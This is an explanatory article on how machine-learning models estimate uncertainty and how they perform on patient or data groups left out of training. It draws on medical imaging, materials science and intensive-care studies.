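p(y* | x*, data) = ∫ p(y* | x*, θ) · p(θ | data) dθ

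Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a network with millions of weights. A common approximation, variational inference, fits a separate normal distribution to each weight. This roughly doubles the number of parameters, and each prediction requires several passes through the network with different random draws of the weights.

Uncertainty about the weights can matter more for distant inputs. If a line through the origin has a slope of 3 with a standard deviation of 0.1, its prediction has a standard deviation of 0.1 at x = 1 and 1 at x = 10. But this covers only uncertainty within the chosen family of models. With unlimited data from y = x² for x between 0 and 1, a Bayesian straight-line model converges to the least-squares line, and its epistemic uncertainty falls to zero everywhere. The model represents its errors as noise with a standard deviation of about 0.07, so at x = 2 it predicts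 1.83 ± 0.07, although the true value is 4.

More flexible networks avoid some of this error, but *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) cites work in which the epistemic uncertainty of Bayesian networks collapsed as the networks grew. One would expect the opposite, since the same data must determine more weights in a larger network.

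### Monte Carlo dropout

Monte Carlo dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during prediction as well as training. For numerical outcomes, *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025), a study of optical pulse measurements, describes running the same input through the network many times, with different parts switched off each time. Each pass gives a mean and a variance. The variance of the means is the estimate of epistemic uncertainty, and the average of the variances is the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty.

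The method needs no extra training if the network already uses dropout, but it multiplies the computation for each prediction by the number of passes. It is meant to work because training makes the thinned networks agree on the training cases, while nothing makes them agree elsewhere. However, how much they disagree also depends on the dropout rate, which the developers choose. For example, if dropout switches off the input to the one-weight model y = wx 10% of the time, and the remaining outputs are scaled up to keep the average the same, the variance of the predictions is w²x²/9. This variance grows as x moves away from zero, regardless of where the training cases lie, and for a given w it is the same after a hundred training cases as after a million.

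### Deep ensembles

Deep ensembles are a simpler method in which developers train several networks from different random starting weights and average their predicted probabilities, as *Training on Test Data with Bayesian Adaptation for Covariate Shift* (Zhou and Levine, 2021) describes. Five networks take five times as much computation to train and run as one, and five times as much storage.

Networks that fit the training data equally well may extrapolate differently, like the two curves that agreed at x = 0, 0.5 and 1 but gave 4 and 7 at x = 2. Random starts may produce such differences, but not necessarily differences of the right size.

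Young illustrates this with an example of extreme lack of overlap. All the training cases lie in one region, where outcomes are fair coin flips. In a second region, either 90% or 10% of outcomes are positive, and a hidden coin flip determines which. The training data contain no information about the hidden flip, so the best prediction for the second region is 50%. Of the 1 bit of uncertainty in that prediction, 0.53 bits are epistemic and 0.47 come from noise. When networks learn from many such problems, every member of an ensemble converges on the prediction of 50%, so their disagreement disappears. In an experiment with eight small networks, the disagreement fell from 0.33 bits early in training to 0.0005 bits later, while the true epistemic uncertainty stayed at 0.53 bits.

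Most ensembles train all their networks on the same dataset, and the networks need not converge on the same prediction. Young proves that, for linear models with more parameters than training cases, the variance between members is proportional to the variance of their random starting weights. Doubling the standard deviation of the starting weights therefore quadruples the estimate of epistemic uncertainty, even though the data are the same.

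Ensemble members can also share an error. Jiménez and colleagues trained an ensemble on a curve that oscillates rapidly, with almost no noise, at low values of x. Regularisation, which discourages complicated fits, made all the networks miss the oscillations in the same way. The ensemble treated these errors as noise and gave a low estimate of epistemic uncertainty where its predictions were systematically wrong. The members also all learn from the same cases, so their disagreement reflects the randomness of training but not how the predictions might have differed with another sample of patients.

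### Distance-aware single networks

Running several networks takes a lot of computation, so some methods use a single network to measure how far an input is from the training data. They compare the network's embeddings of the inputs rather than raw pixels or measurements. An embedding is a list of numbers from one of the network's later layers, and similar cases should have embeddings that are close together.

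Two well-known methods, SNGP (spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process) and DUE (deterministic uncertainty estimation), put a form of Gaussian process on top of the embedding. SNGP constrains the network's weights, and DUE trains the embedding to preserve distances (Slavutsky and Blei, 2025, *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*).

The method of Kotelevskii and colleagues can be added to a network after training. It estimates the probability of each class, η, from the labels of the training cases nearest to the new one. For two classes, its epistemic estimate is proportional to

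√[η(1 − η) / (N · p(x))]

where N is the number of training cases and p(x) is their density around the new input. If the density falls to a hundredth, the estimate becomes ten times as large. It requires one pass through the network and a search for the nearest training cases.

These methods depend on the embedding retaining the features that make a case unfamiliar. Training encourages a network to keep features that separate the classes it was trained on, and the network may discard others. An X-ray network trained only on adults might not capture the growth plates in children's bones, so the embedding of a child's X-ray could fall among those of adults and be treated as familiar.

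Distance from the training data is also an imperfect guide to error. Slavutsky and Blei compare two training sets for a logistic regression with one input. If the training cases lie near the boundary between the classes, the model can still do well on distant cases, because their class is obvious. If they lie only at the extremes, the model can fail in the middle, because it had no training cases there to locate the boundary.

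### Methods that use the new inputs

A standard Bayesian network cannot learn from new inputs whose outcomes are unknown. Zhou and Levine explain that the model treats the process that generates the inputs as independent of the rule that links them to outcomes. Seeing new inputs alone therefore does not change the distribution over the weights. A method needs an additional assumption to learn from such inputs.

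Zhou and Levine assume that the new inputs have clear labels, even though those labels are unknown. Their method adjusts each member of an ensemble to make more confident predictions on the new inputs, while keeping its weights close to values that fit the training data. Each member tends to become overconfident, so the method depends on the members disagreeing. Assuming clear labels is reasonable for photographs of cars and bicycles, but much less so for predicting deaths in intensive care.

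Slavutsky and Blei instead use a prior that makes the model less certain when a new input is unlike the training data. For a yes-or-no outcome, the prior probability of a set of weights is proportional to the product of p(1 − p) over all the training inputs and the new one, where p is the probability those weights give to a positive outcome. The factor for the new input is 0.25 if p = 0.5 and about 0.01 if p = 0.99, so the prior favours the less certain prediction by about 25 to 1. Training outcomes can outweigh this preference only if they bear on the new case.

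A second network avoids the need to fit a new model for every input. It takes the new input's embedding and the average embedding of the training data, and outputs a distribution over the weights in the main network's last layer. Training it requires examples of shift, which come from drawing small random samples of the training data, some of which will have an unusual mix by chance. The training objective also penalizes uneven performance across the samples.

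Slavutsky and Blei prove that with enough samples, at least one will probably be close to the target mix. Their basic result requires every kind of target input to occur in the training data. The number of samples needed can be very large, whereas their experiments drew 10 or 30. In the two-group example, where B makes up 10% of the source and 70% of the target, only about one in five billion random samples of 20 contains 14 or more members of B.

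The experiments compared the new method with SNGP, DUE and density uncertainty layers, a related method that uses the density of the training data. In one simulation, the models were trained on inputs between 0 and 0.5 and tested on inputs between 0 and 1, with noise that increased with the input. The new method had a typical error of 0.068, against 0.081 for the best alternative. In a classification task where the training data left out the middle of the input range, the new method tied with density uncertainty layers at 90% accuracy and had a lower calibration error, 0.011 against 0.018.

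On real data, the method was the most accurate in all six image experiments and had the lowest average error on all three regression datasets. The image experiments used blurred or low-contrast pictures, and photographs of faces in which the share of people with an attribute such as heavy makeup fell from 90% to 10%. These results measure how accurate the predictions were, not whether the stated uncertainty was right. The rarer kind of case always made up about 10% of the training data, so no group was missing entirely. The comparison did not include deep ensembles or Monte Carlo dropout.

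### Can anyone separate the two kinds?

In practice, the aleatoric and epistemic estimates often rise and fall together. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) reports that Mucsányi and colleagues found rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 for all twelve methods they tested (Paplhám and colleagues give the lower end as 0.78). A rank correlation of 1 means that both estimates rank the inputs identically. The aleatoric estimates were about as good as the epistemic ones at detecting unfamiliar inputs, and the epistemic estimates were about as good at predicting where human labellers disagreed. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025) found a rank correlation of 0.91 for one of its Bayesian networks.

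One reason is that a model has to estimate the noise from the same limited data. If it has no cases from a region, it also has no data on how noisy outcomes are there. Predictions for unfamiliar images also tend to be spread more evenly over the classes, which raises the aleatoric estimate. In the formula of Kotelevskii and colleagues, the epistemic part itself depends on the noise. At equal density, it is about five times as large where η is 0.5 as where η is 0.99.

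Definitions of epistemic uncertainty also conflict. Kirchhof and colleagues consider a learner that has ruled out every model except two, one that gives a probability of 0 and one that gives 1. Its epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if the term means disagreement between models, but close to its minimum if it means the number of models that remain. Similarly, the error of a straight line fitted to a curve is irreducible if only straight lines are allowed, but reducible if the model can change.

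Even defining epistemic uncertainty as "reducible by more data" can contradict the standard formula. In a noiseless version of Young's two-region example, outcomes in the second region are either all positive or all negative. The mutual information there is 1 bit, so the formula counts all the uncertainty as epistemic. A single outcome from the second region would remove that uncertainty, but no amount of data from the first region would reduce it. Young therefore distinguishes epistemic uncertainty that more of the same data would reduce from the kind that only data from elsewhere would reduce. A model trained without group B has the second kind, so a hospital would not reduce it by collecting more records from group A.

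Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that the labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are too few for all the quantities researchers use them to describe. They propose starting from a decision and the loss each possible mistake causes, and defining uncertainty as the loss a decision-maker expects, given current beliefs, from the best available action. This uncertainty is a variance if the loss is squared error, and an entropy if the loss is logarithmic. How much of it can be reduced depends on which data someone plans to collect. They also show that with little data, mutual information can be a poor estimate of how much uncertainty more data would eventually remove.

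Defenders of the distinction have answered several of these points. In *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026) derive many of the competing measures from one general formula by changing the loss, and argue that the measures disagree because their losses differ, not because they contradict each other. This explains why an entropy and a variance can rank the same inputs differently, but it gives a model no information about a region where it has no data.

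Paplhám and colleagues respond to the evidence on correlation by arguing that a model may make most of its avoidable errors on ambiguous inputs. The true quantities may therefore be correlated, in which case accurate estimates of them would be too. So they compared fourteen methods against estimates of the model's excess error, using images that many people had labelled. They took the spread of the labels as a measure of the real ambiguity. Methods that did well on this test could do badly at detecting unfamiliar inputs, and vice versa.

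The reason, according to their theory, is that the best possible score for detecting inputs from a new population is the importance weight, which does not depend on what the model predicts. A patient can be unusual in a way that is unrelated to the outcome, or look ordinary but belong to a group that the model fits badly.

Other researchers try to design models that keep the two estimates separate. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) gives each estimate its own part of the network and its own training target. The target is avoidable prediction error for the epistemic estimate and persistent ambiguity in the labels for the aleatoric one. This substantially reduced the correlation between the two estimates on five benchmarks without making the predictions worse. But both targets require labelled cases, so the epistemic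 estimate for a group with no labels is itself an extrapolation.

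## What does leaving a group out of training show, and how is such a test built?

Checking how a model performs on a group it was not trained on requires outcomes from that group. Researchers can take a dataset that includes the group, train a model on the rest of the data, and test it on the group's known outcomes. This held-out-group test measures how often a model trained without B errs on B, a figure that was missing from the severe case of the two-group example.

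### Building the test

Testers choose a group by a recorded attribute, such as sex, age or hospital, and remove all its members from the training data. They must also remove them from the validation data, which developers use to choose settings and decide when to stop training. Otherwise the model will have partly adapted to the group, even if it never trained on any of its members. The group stays in the test set, where the testers score the model's predictions for it separately.

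The score on B should be compared with the score of a model trained on both groups. Suppose a model trained only on A errs on 5% of A and 30% of B. Some of that gap may exist because B's outcomes are noisier or harder to predict. If the model trained on both groups errs on 20% of B, then leaving B out accounts for 10 percentage points of the gap, and the other 15 have some other cause.

The two models also need the same number of training cases, or the first might do worse simply because removing B left it with less data. Outcome rates should also match between the groups. If pneumonia is twice as common among the women in a dataset as among the men, a model trained only on men learns a base rate that is too low for women, and the test mixes label shift with the effect of unfamiliar inputs. Matching makes the cause of a failure clearer, but the matched population is artificial, so the scores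 do not predict how often the model will err in a real clinic.

A random split cannot show how a model performs on a group it was not trained on, because a group missing from the training data is then missing from the test data too. Researchers also leave groups out for reasons unrelated to testing. In *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024) examined 280 uses of datasets across 142 publications on fairness in machine learning. They found that researchers commonly delete small minorities while preparing the data, or merge them into a single "other" group, often just to reduce the problem to two groups.

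### Chest X-rays of men and women

In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) used a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, labelled for 14 conditions such as pneumonia, hernia and collapsed lung. They trained one neural network on images of men only and another on images of women only, with the same number of cases of each disease, and tested both networks on each sex. They repeated the experiment with 20 random splits of the data.

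Each network had a lower AUC on the sex missing from its training data than the network trained on that sex. The diseases were equally common in the training sets, so differences in prevalence cannot explain this. Larrazabal and colleagues attribute it to structural differences between the images of men and women.

They also trained networks on mixtures of images from men and women. When one sex made up only 25% of the training images, the average AUC for that sex across the 14 diseases was significantly lower than with a balanced set. Networks trained on a balanced set did about as well on each sex as networks trained only on that sex. Since the total number of images was fixed, this means that replacing half the images of men with images of women did not measurably lower the AUC for men.

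The 20 splits reuse the same patients, so a significance test that treats them as independent overstates the certainty. But the same pattern appeared with two other network designs and in a second collection of 224,316 X-rays, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

### How many cases does a group need?

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, propose a formula for how the loss on a group depends on the training data:

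loss on group g ≈ c₁ · n_g^(−a) + c₂ · n^(−b) + c₃

Here n_g is the number of training cases from the group and n is the number from all groups. The first term is the part of the loss that only the group's own cases reduce, the second is the part that cases from any group reduce, and c₃ is the loss that remains however much data there is. For example, if the lines for two groups have the same slope but different intercepts, cases from both groups help estimate the slope, but only a group's own cases help estimate its intercept.

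Rolf and colleagues fitted the formula to five datasets. In one, a network classified pictures by whether their subject moves by air or land, and the groups were animals (birds and horses) and vehicles (planes and cars). Pictures of vehicles contributed almost nothing to accuracy on animals. The exponent a was 0.47 for animals, so ten times as many animal pictures would cut the loss on animals by about two thirds. In a set of skin-lesion images, the exponent for patients aged 55 or over was only 0.20, so ten times as many cases from this group would cut the loss on it by just 37%. Rolf and colleagues warn that quite different parameter values can fit the same data.

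With the total number of training cases held fixed, the average loss rose sharply when animals made up less than about 10% of the training data in the picture task, or when older patients made up less than about 20% in the skin lesion task. The formula also implies that small groups should often be overrepresented in the training data. If two groups have the same constants, a is 0.5, and one group makes up 10% of the population, the average loss is lowest when that group makes up about 19% of the training data. Reweighting and related methods helped most when a group's share was very small, but they helped less than collecting a better mix of data.

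The formula does not cover a group that is missing entirely from the training data. Its first term grows without limit as n_g approaches zero, and the fits apply only above a minimum group size, which ranged from 50 to 2,500 cases. Measuring the loss on a missing group requires leaving that group out of training and then testing on it.

In a more recent study, *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026) varied the mix of patients more finely. They built seven training sets of about 3,500 images each, ranging from only men to only women, with equal numbers of benign and malignant lesions and matched ages. They kept one image per patient, so no patient could appear in both the training and test data, and repeated each experiment five times.

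Their standard network did better on men when the training set was 100%, 95% or 75% male. It did equally well on both sexes when the set was balanced, 75% female or 95% female, and better on women when it was entirely female. About 175 images of men were therefore enough to close the gap for men, but five times as many images of women did not close it for women. Raumanns and colleagues ran each mix only five times and did no significance tests. They note that an earlier study found no significant gap between the sexes in a commercial network trained on more than 150,000 images, mostly of men. They suggest that the size of its training set explains the difference. The formula supports this, since even a small share of 150,000 images can be many images.

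Age had a different effect. Patients aged 50 or under had the highest AUC whichever ages dominated the training data, even when they supplied only about 120 images, or 5% of the total. The AUC generally fell with age even when all age groups were equally represented. Raumanns and colleagues suggest that wrinkles and changes in pigment hide the signs of cancer in older skin. A tester who left out the oldest patients and saw a poor score on them could easily blame their absence, which is why the test needs a comparison model that has seen the group. (The age comparison is also less clean than the one for sex, because the training sets ranged from 2,348 to 4,740 images.)

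### New breeds of dog

Outside medicine, held-out-group tests can be much larger. In *BREEDS*, Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2020) built such tests from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. They grouped similar classes into broader ones, then randomly split the original classes within each group between training and test. A network might learn "dog" from poodles and terriers, then have to recognise a Dalmatian as a dog. The four benchmarks have 13 to 30 broad classes, each with 4 to 20 subclasses.

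Accuracy fell by more than 30% in most cases. To check that the task was still possible, Santurkar and colleagues showed people pictures grouped into two unnamed broad classes, then asked them to sort pictures of the unseen subclasses into those classes. People did only slightly worse on these than on new pictures of the familiar subclasses. The best network did better than people on the familiar subclasses but worse on the unseen ones. The comparison favours people somewhat, since most of them had already seen some of the "unseen" subclasses, such as Dalmatians, outside the study.

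The researchers then retrained only the last layer of each network, using labelled pictures of the new subclasses. This recovered much of the lost accuracy but did not match networks trained on those subclasses from the start. The earlier layers had therefore learned some, but not all, of the features needed for the new subclasses. Training methods meant to make networks robust to noise or small changes in the image preserved at most a few percentage points more of the original accuracy.

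### New elements that are not really new

In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) ran more than 700 held-out-group tests on crystal databases. Most of their analysis concerns formation energy, the energy change when a compound forms from its elements. In one series, they removed every compound containing a given element, trained on the rest, and tested on the removed compounds. The energies come from quantum-mechanical calculations, so the same physical rule applies to every compound. The tests are therefore close to pure covariate shift, provided that the inputs describe each compound fully.

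They scored the models with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the test set's average, and negative for worse ones. The best model, a neural network that represents each crystal as a graph of atoms and bonds, scored above 0.95 for 85% of the left-out elements in one database. A much simpler model based on decision trees did so for 68%.

Most of the left-out elements resembled neighbouring elements in the training data, because the models represented each element by properties such as its position in the periodic table and how strongly it attracts electrons. A language model that received the crystals as text did worst in most of these tests, although it did well on a random split. It treated each element's symbol as a separate word, with no built-in information about which elements are alike.

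Li and colleagues measured how unfamiliar the test compounds were by mapping the models' representations of them to two dimensions and estimating the density of training compounds around each one. When they left magnesium compounds out of training, 76% of those compounds still lay in regions well covered by the training data. In the same test with oxygen compounds, 87% lay outside such regions. R² was close to 0 for that 87% and above 0.9 for the rest. An earlier study had found that large models trained on simpler crystals could predict accurately for crystals of five or more elements, and called this an emergent ability. By Li and colleagues' measure, 92% of those crystals were in well-covered regions.

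The models failed mainly on compounds containing hydrogen, fluorine or oxygen when these elements were left out of training, and more data did not reliably help. The error on fluorine compounds increased as the training set without fluorine grew from 100 compounds to 100,000. In the largest database, the error on hydrogen compounds rose fivefold as the training set grew from 10,000 compounds to a million, while the error on compounds like those in the training set kept falling. A developer who looked only at a random test split would conclude that the model trained on more data was better everywhere.

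Li and colleagues call the easy tests interpolation, but the term has a stricter meaning. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) count a new case as interpolation only if it lies within the convex hull of the training data, the smallest region without dents that contains every training case. They argue that with more than 100 inputs, new cases almost never lie within it. By that definition, nearly every test of a large model is extrapolation, including a random split, so the density of similar training cases is a more useful guide. It is still imperfect, as some crystals in well-covered regions had large errors.

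### Groups that hardly differ

A good score on a left-out group may only mean that the group was not very different from the training data. In *Does imbalance in chest X-ray datasets produce biased deep learning approaches* (2022), Álvarez-Rodríguez, de Moura and colleagues trained networks to recognise COVID-19 on X-rays, using 11 different mixes of men and women and six training sets that each contained a single age range. Sex had a slight effect, and age had a more consistent but also small one.

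One explanation is that COVID-19 looks much the same in all these patients. Another is that the test was too easy. All the COVID-19 images came from one hospital group and all the others from a separate public dataset, so a network could have told them apart by differences in equipment or image processing. That would work equally well for men and women of any age. The scores alone cannot rule this out, but testing on COVID-19 and other images from a single hospital could.

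### Hiding an attribute is not the same as removing a group

Testers must also decide whether to give the model the attribute that defines the group. In a training set of men only, sex never varies, so the model cannot learn from the data what difference it makes. Testers may therefore leave sex out of the inputs, but the effect of doing so depends on the other inputs.

A model may be able to infer an attribute such as sex from its other inputs. Raumanns and colleagues trained a network to predict a patient's sex from a picture of a skin lesion, and it reached an AUC of 0.73 with balanced training data. They also cite studies in which networks predicted sex and age from chest X-rays with high accuracy. Deleting the "sex" column from such data would not remove the differences between images of women and men, so a model trained only on men would still face unfamiliar inputs when given images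 of women.

If the attribute affects the outcome and the model cannot infer it from the inputs, hiding it creates a conditional shift, as in the earlier example of young and old patients with a cough. A model trained only on the young patients would give the old ones a 2% risk of pneumonia instead of 10%. The cough is the only input and is the same for both groups, so no uncertainty estimate based on it could flag the old patients. If the model also received an X-ray that revealed the patient's age, the same experiment would test covariate shift without overlap, and an uncertainty estimate could flag them.

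To find out which case applies, testers can train a classifier to tell the groups apart using the remaining inputs, and check whether adding the attribute improves predictions when both groups are in the training data. If the classifier can't tell the groups apart but the attribute improves predictions, a failure on the left-out group is not evidence against a method designed to detect unfamiliar inputs.

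### From one excluded group to another

The result for one group may not hold for others. In the skin-lesion study, leaving out women had a larger effect than leaving out men. Among the crystals, the graph-based network scored best on a random split and did much better than the other models on easy elements such as iron. A random forest (an average of many decision trees) was among the worst models on a random split but the best or second-best on hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen, so testing only on iron would have led to the wrong choice of model for hydrogen.

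Removing a group can also affect predictions for the groups that remain. Rolf and colleagues removed one study at a time from a skin-lesion collection that combined several. This usually reduced accuracy on the removed study. The largest study supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images and contained only benign lesions. But leaving it out raised the AUC on all the other studies from 0.890 to 0.905.

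Repeating a test with different groups shows how far its result carries over. *Encoding Hierarchical Information in Neural Networks helps in Subpopulation Shift* (2021) did this for one of the BREEDS benchmarks, using two further sets of unseen subclasses. Networks that learned the hierarchy of classes were the most accurate on all three sets. This is fairly weak evidence about other kinds of groups, because all the pictures came from ImageNet and the sets shared some subclasses. (ImageNet had no more kinds of wolf to use.)

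### Every subpopulation above a given size

Testers can leave out only the groups they think of, and the model may do worst on people with a combination of traits that nobody has considered. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) gives the example of a model that predicts doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. Its errors varied much more across combinations of age and race than across either one alone.

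Their method evaluates a model on all subpopulations above a chosen size at once. The evaluators pick a set of attributes, such as age, race and income, and a minimum share α of the population. The worst-case loss is the highest average loss over any subpopulation that is defined by those attributes and makes up at least α of the data. To calculate it, they estimate the expected loss for each combination of attributes, then average those estimates over the fraction α of the population where they are highest.

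In the two-group example, the model errs on 5% of A, which makes up 90% of the source population, and on 20% of B. For α = 10%, the worst subpopulation is B, with an error of 20%. For α = 1/7, it is all of B plus enough of A to give a mix of 70% B and 30% A. The target population has the same mix, so the worst-case error is 15.5%. For α = 30%, the worst-case error is 10%. If the developers can accept an error of 10%, the model is good enough for every subpopulation that makes up at least 30% of the data. Li, Namkoong and Xia call this threshold a certificate of robustness, and a lower threshold means a more robust model.

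The expected loss for each combination of attributes is unknown, so a second model has to predict it from cases the first model did not train on. The method includes a correction for the second model's errors, but rare combinations still provide little data.

The guarantee also depends on overlap. A subpopulation that makes up at least a fraction α of the data never has an importance weight above 1/α. A group missing from the data would need an infinite weight, so the guarantee does not cover it, whatever the value of α.

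### Protecting the groups one knows about

Developers can also train a model to do better on its weakest group, rather than only evaluate it there. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) chooses the model whose worst loss across the labelled groups is lowest. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* that this gives no direct control over the loss on a group that nobody has labelled.

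Suppose there are three groups of equal size, and the developers have labels only for the first two. One model has error rates of 10%, 12% and 8%, and another has 11%, 11% and 30%. Group DRO selects the second model, because its worst error on a labelled group is 11% instead of 12%. Ordinary training selects the first, because its average error is 10% instead of about 17%.

Gourabathina and colleagues study what happens when the robust objective leaves out one group. They prove that in any population divided into groups, there is at least one group for which either ordinary training was already optimal for the remaining groups, or some model that is optimal for them does worse on the omitted group than ordinary training does. The theorem does not imply that every omitted group does worse. It also concerns a group that is in the training data but has no label, which is a milder problem than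 having no cases from that group.

In their experiments, they revealed one attribute, such as race, and measured accuracy on the worst group across all attributes or combinations. Group DRO raised that accuracy by 15 to 28 percentage points over ordinary training in the five settings where they tried it, which involved chest X-rays and offensive online comments. Protecting known groups can therefore help others, perhaps because their members share difficulties. Other methods did much worse in some settings. Invariant risk minimisation, which looks for patterns that hold in every known group, was about 90% accurate on the worst group of heart patients when the developers tuned it without group labels. When they tuned it to protect the worst age group, that figure fell to 45%, compared with 91% for ordinary training.

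## Do uncertainty estimates flag patients of a kind the model never saw?

A held-out-group test can also check whether a model's uncertainty estimates help protect patients from the group left out of training. Such tests seem to have produced opposite results. In a study of infants, withholding the most uncertain predictions cut the error by nearly half. In studies of intensive-care patients, uncertainty was mostly no better than chance at identifying the group left out.

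### Treatment effects and overlap

The infant study concerns treatment effects. A doctor who is choosing a treatment wants to know how much difference it would make to a particular patient. For patients with inputs x, the average effect is

μ₁(x) − μ₀(x)

where μ₁(x) is the expected outcome with the treatment and μ₀(x) the expected outcome without it. Nobody observes both outcomes for the same patient. A simple method, the T-learner, fits one model to treated patients to estimate μ₁ and another to untreated patients to estimate μ₀, then subtracts. It assumes that the inputs include everything that affects both the choice of treatment and the outcome.

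The method also needs overlap between treated and untreated patients, which means that every patient's propensity score, the probability of receiving the treatment given their inputs x, must be above 0 and below 1. If doctors never give a drug to patients with kidney failure, the model of treated outcomes, μ₁, has no such patients to learn from. *Identifying Causal-Effect Inference Failure with Uncertainty-Aware Models* (Jesson, Shalit and colleagues, 2020) treats this as a covariate shift. The source population of μ₁ is treated patients, none of whom have kidney failure, but people use the model for anyone who might receive the drug. If a patient is unlike anyone in the data, there is a covariate shift for both μ₁ and the model of untreated outcomes.

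The usual remedy, trimming, discards patients whose propensity score is close to 0 or 1, so these patients receive no recommendation. Jesson and colleagues instead withhold recommendations when the epistemic uncertainty is high. They use Monte Carlo dropout to draw 100 versions of the models, and take the variance of the 100 estimated effects as the uncertainty. Suppose every version predicts that a child would score 90 on a test without treatment, but the predictions with treatment range from 80 to 110. The estimated effect then ranges from −10 to +20, so the model should probably make no recommendation.

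A propensity score gives the proportion of similar patients who received the treatment, but not how many there were. To show why the number matters, the researchers built a dataset from images of handwritten digits, with a treatment effect of +1 for even digits and −1 for odd ones. Half the images were nines. Only one in nine of these was treated, but that was still about 666 images, twice as many as for most other digits. Every image of a two was treated, so the data contained no untreated twos. A good policy would therefore withhold predictions for twos first and for nines last.

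A conventional propensity rule withholds the twos, but it also starts to withhold nines, because their score of 0.11 is close to zero. Jesson and colleagues warn that such a rule can be worse than withholding cases at random, though it was not in the one model for which they give exact figures. With half of the cases withheld, the root-mean-square error in that model's estimated effect was 0.30 when cases were withheld at random, 0.23 when they were withheld by propensity and 0.04 when they were withheld by uncertainty.

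### Leaving out unmarried mothers

The held-out-group test used data from the Infant Health and Development Program, a randomised trial of specialist home visits. The dataset covers 747 children, 139 of them treated, with 25 covariates that describe the children and their mothers. The covariates and treatments are real, but the outcomes are simulated, so researchers know the true effect for each child. (The dataset leaves out treated children of non-white mothers, to make the two groups differ. The remaining children of non-white mothers therefore have no treated counterparts.)

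Jesson and colleagues removed the children of unmarried mothers, about half of the total, from the training data and hid marital status from the models. The 75 test children came from both groups, and they repeated the experiment on 1,000 versions of the dataset. The table gives the error in the estimated effect when each policy was set to withhold half the cases.

| Model | Random | Propensity | Uncertainty |
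|---|---|---|---|
| T-learner | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| TARNet | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Dragonnet | 2.4 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| CFR-MMD | 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| CEVAE | 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| BART | 2.6 | 2.7 | 1.8 |

The first five are Bayesian versions of neural networks that estimate effects, and BART adds up the predictions of many small decision trees. Uncertainty-based rejection gave the lowest error for all six.

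Withholding cases at random leaves the average error about the same, so the "random" column also shows roughly how the models did without rejection. On the original dataset, with unmarried mothers in the training data, the T-learner's error under random rejection was 1.0. Leaving those mothers out raised it to 2.3, and uncertainty-based rejection lowered it to 1.3. Part of the rise must come from less data, because removing the group cut the training set from about 470 children to about 230.

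The propensity policy was unlikely to do well in this test, because a model of who receives home visits, fitted to married mothers, contains no information about whether a new mother resembles them. A detector of unfamiliar inputs would have been a stronger baseline.

The researchers set each "half withheld" threshold to reject half of the training cases, all of which had married mothers. If unmarried mothers tended to receive higher uncertainty, the same threshold would have withheld more than half of the test cases. For example, if it rejected 50% of the married mothers and 80% of the unmarried ones, about 65% of test children would have received no recommendation. The uncertainty policy may therefore have been left with easier cases to predict than the random policy. But its error rate was lower at every threshold, so this is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

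### Was it purely a covariate shift?

Hiding marital status may have changed more than the mix of inputs. The simulation generates outcomes from the covariates and the treatment, and Jesson and colleagues do not say whether those outcomes depended on marital status. If they did, the shift was partly conditional, as in the example of hiding age from a model for patients with a cough. It would be only partly conditional because a logistic regression could predict marital status from the other covariates with 75% accuracy, compared with about 52% for always guessing the larger group. Also, any effect of marital status that was the same with and without treatment would cancel out when the model subtracts one outcome from the other.

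A conditional shift of this kind would have made the test harder, because an uncertainty estimate could not have detected it. Hiding the attribute therefore does not explain the good result for uncertainty-based rejection.

The association between marital status and treatment is more puzzling. Jesson and colleagues call it mild but give a log odds ratio of 2.22, which corresponds to an odds ratio of about 9. With 19% of the children treated overall and two groups of about equal size, the treatment rates would be roughly 31% and 5%, a difference few people would call mild. If 2.22 were the odds ratio itself, the rates would be about 24% and 13%, which fits the description better.

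They wanted a weak association between marital status and treatment so that the test would measure covariate shift and not hidden confounding, in which an unrecorded factor affects both treatment and outcome. Marital status could not confound the training data, since every mother there was married, but a strong association would change how many treated children were left. A training set of 230 would include about 70 treated children if married mothers were the more heavily treated group, but only about a dozen if they were the less heavily treated one. With only a dozen, much of the error could come from the shortage of treated children rather than from unfamiliar mothers.

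### Removing groups of intensive-care patients

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Classification and Risk Prediction on Medical Tabular Data*, Meijerink, Cinà and Tonutti (2020) ran similar tests on 21,139 intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital. Their models predicted death in hospital from the first 48 hours of data. They removed one group at a time from the training data, such as women or patients with thyroid disorders, and compared the model's uncertainty about that group with its uncertainty about familiar patients. They summarised the comparison as an AUC, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

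For most groups the AUC was close to 0.5, whether the uncertainty came from an ensemble of five networks, Monte Carlo dropout or a set of logistic regressions. Emergency admissions were the easiest group to detect. Uncertainty was lower for patients with planned admissions than for familiar patients.

Those two exceptions probably have little to do with unfamiliarity. The measure of uncertainty was the entropy of the predicted probability, which is highest for a prediction of 50%. Only 3.4% of patients with planned admissions died, compared with 14.8% of emergency patients. A model that correctly predicted a low risk of death for planned admissions would have low entropy for them, even if its training data included no such patients.

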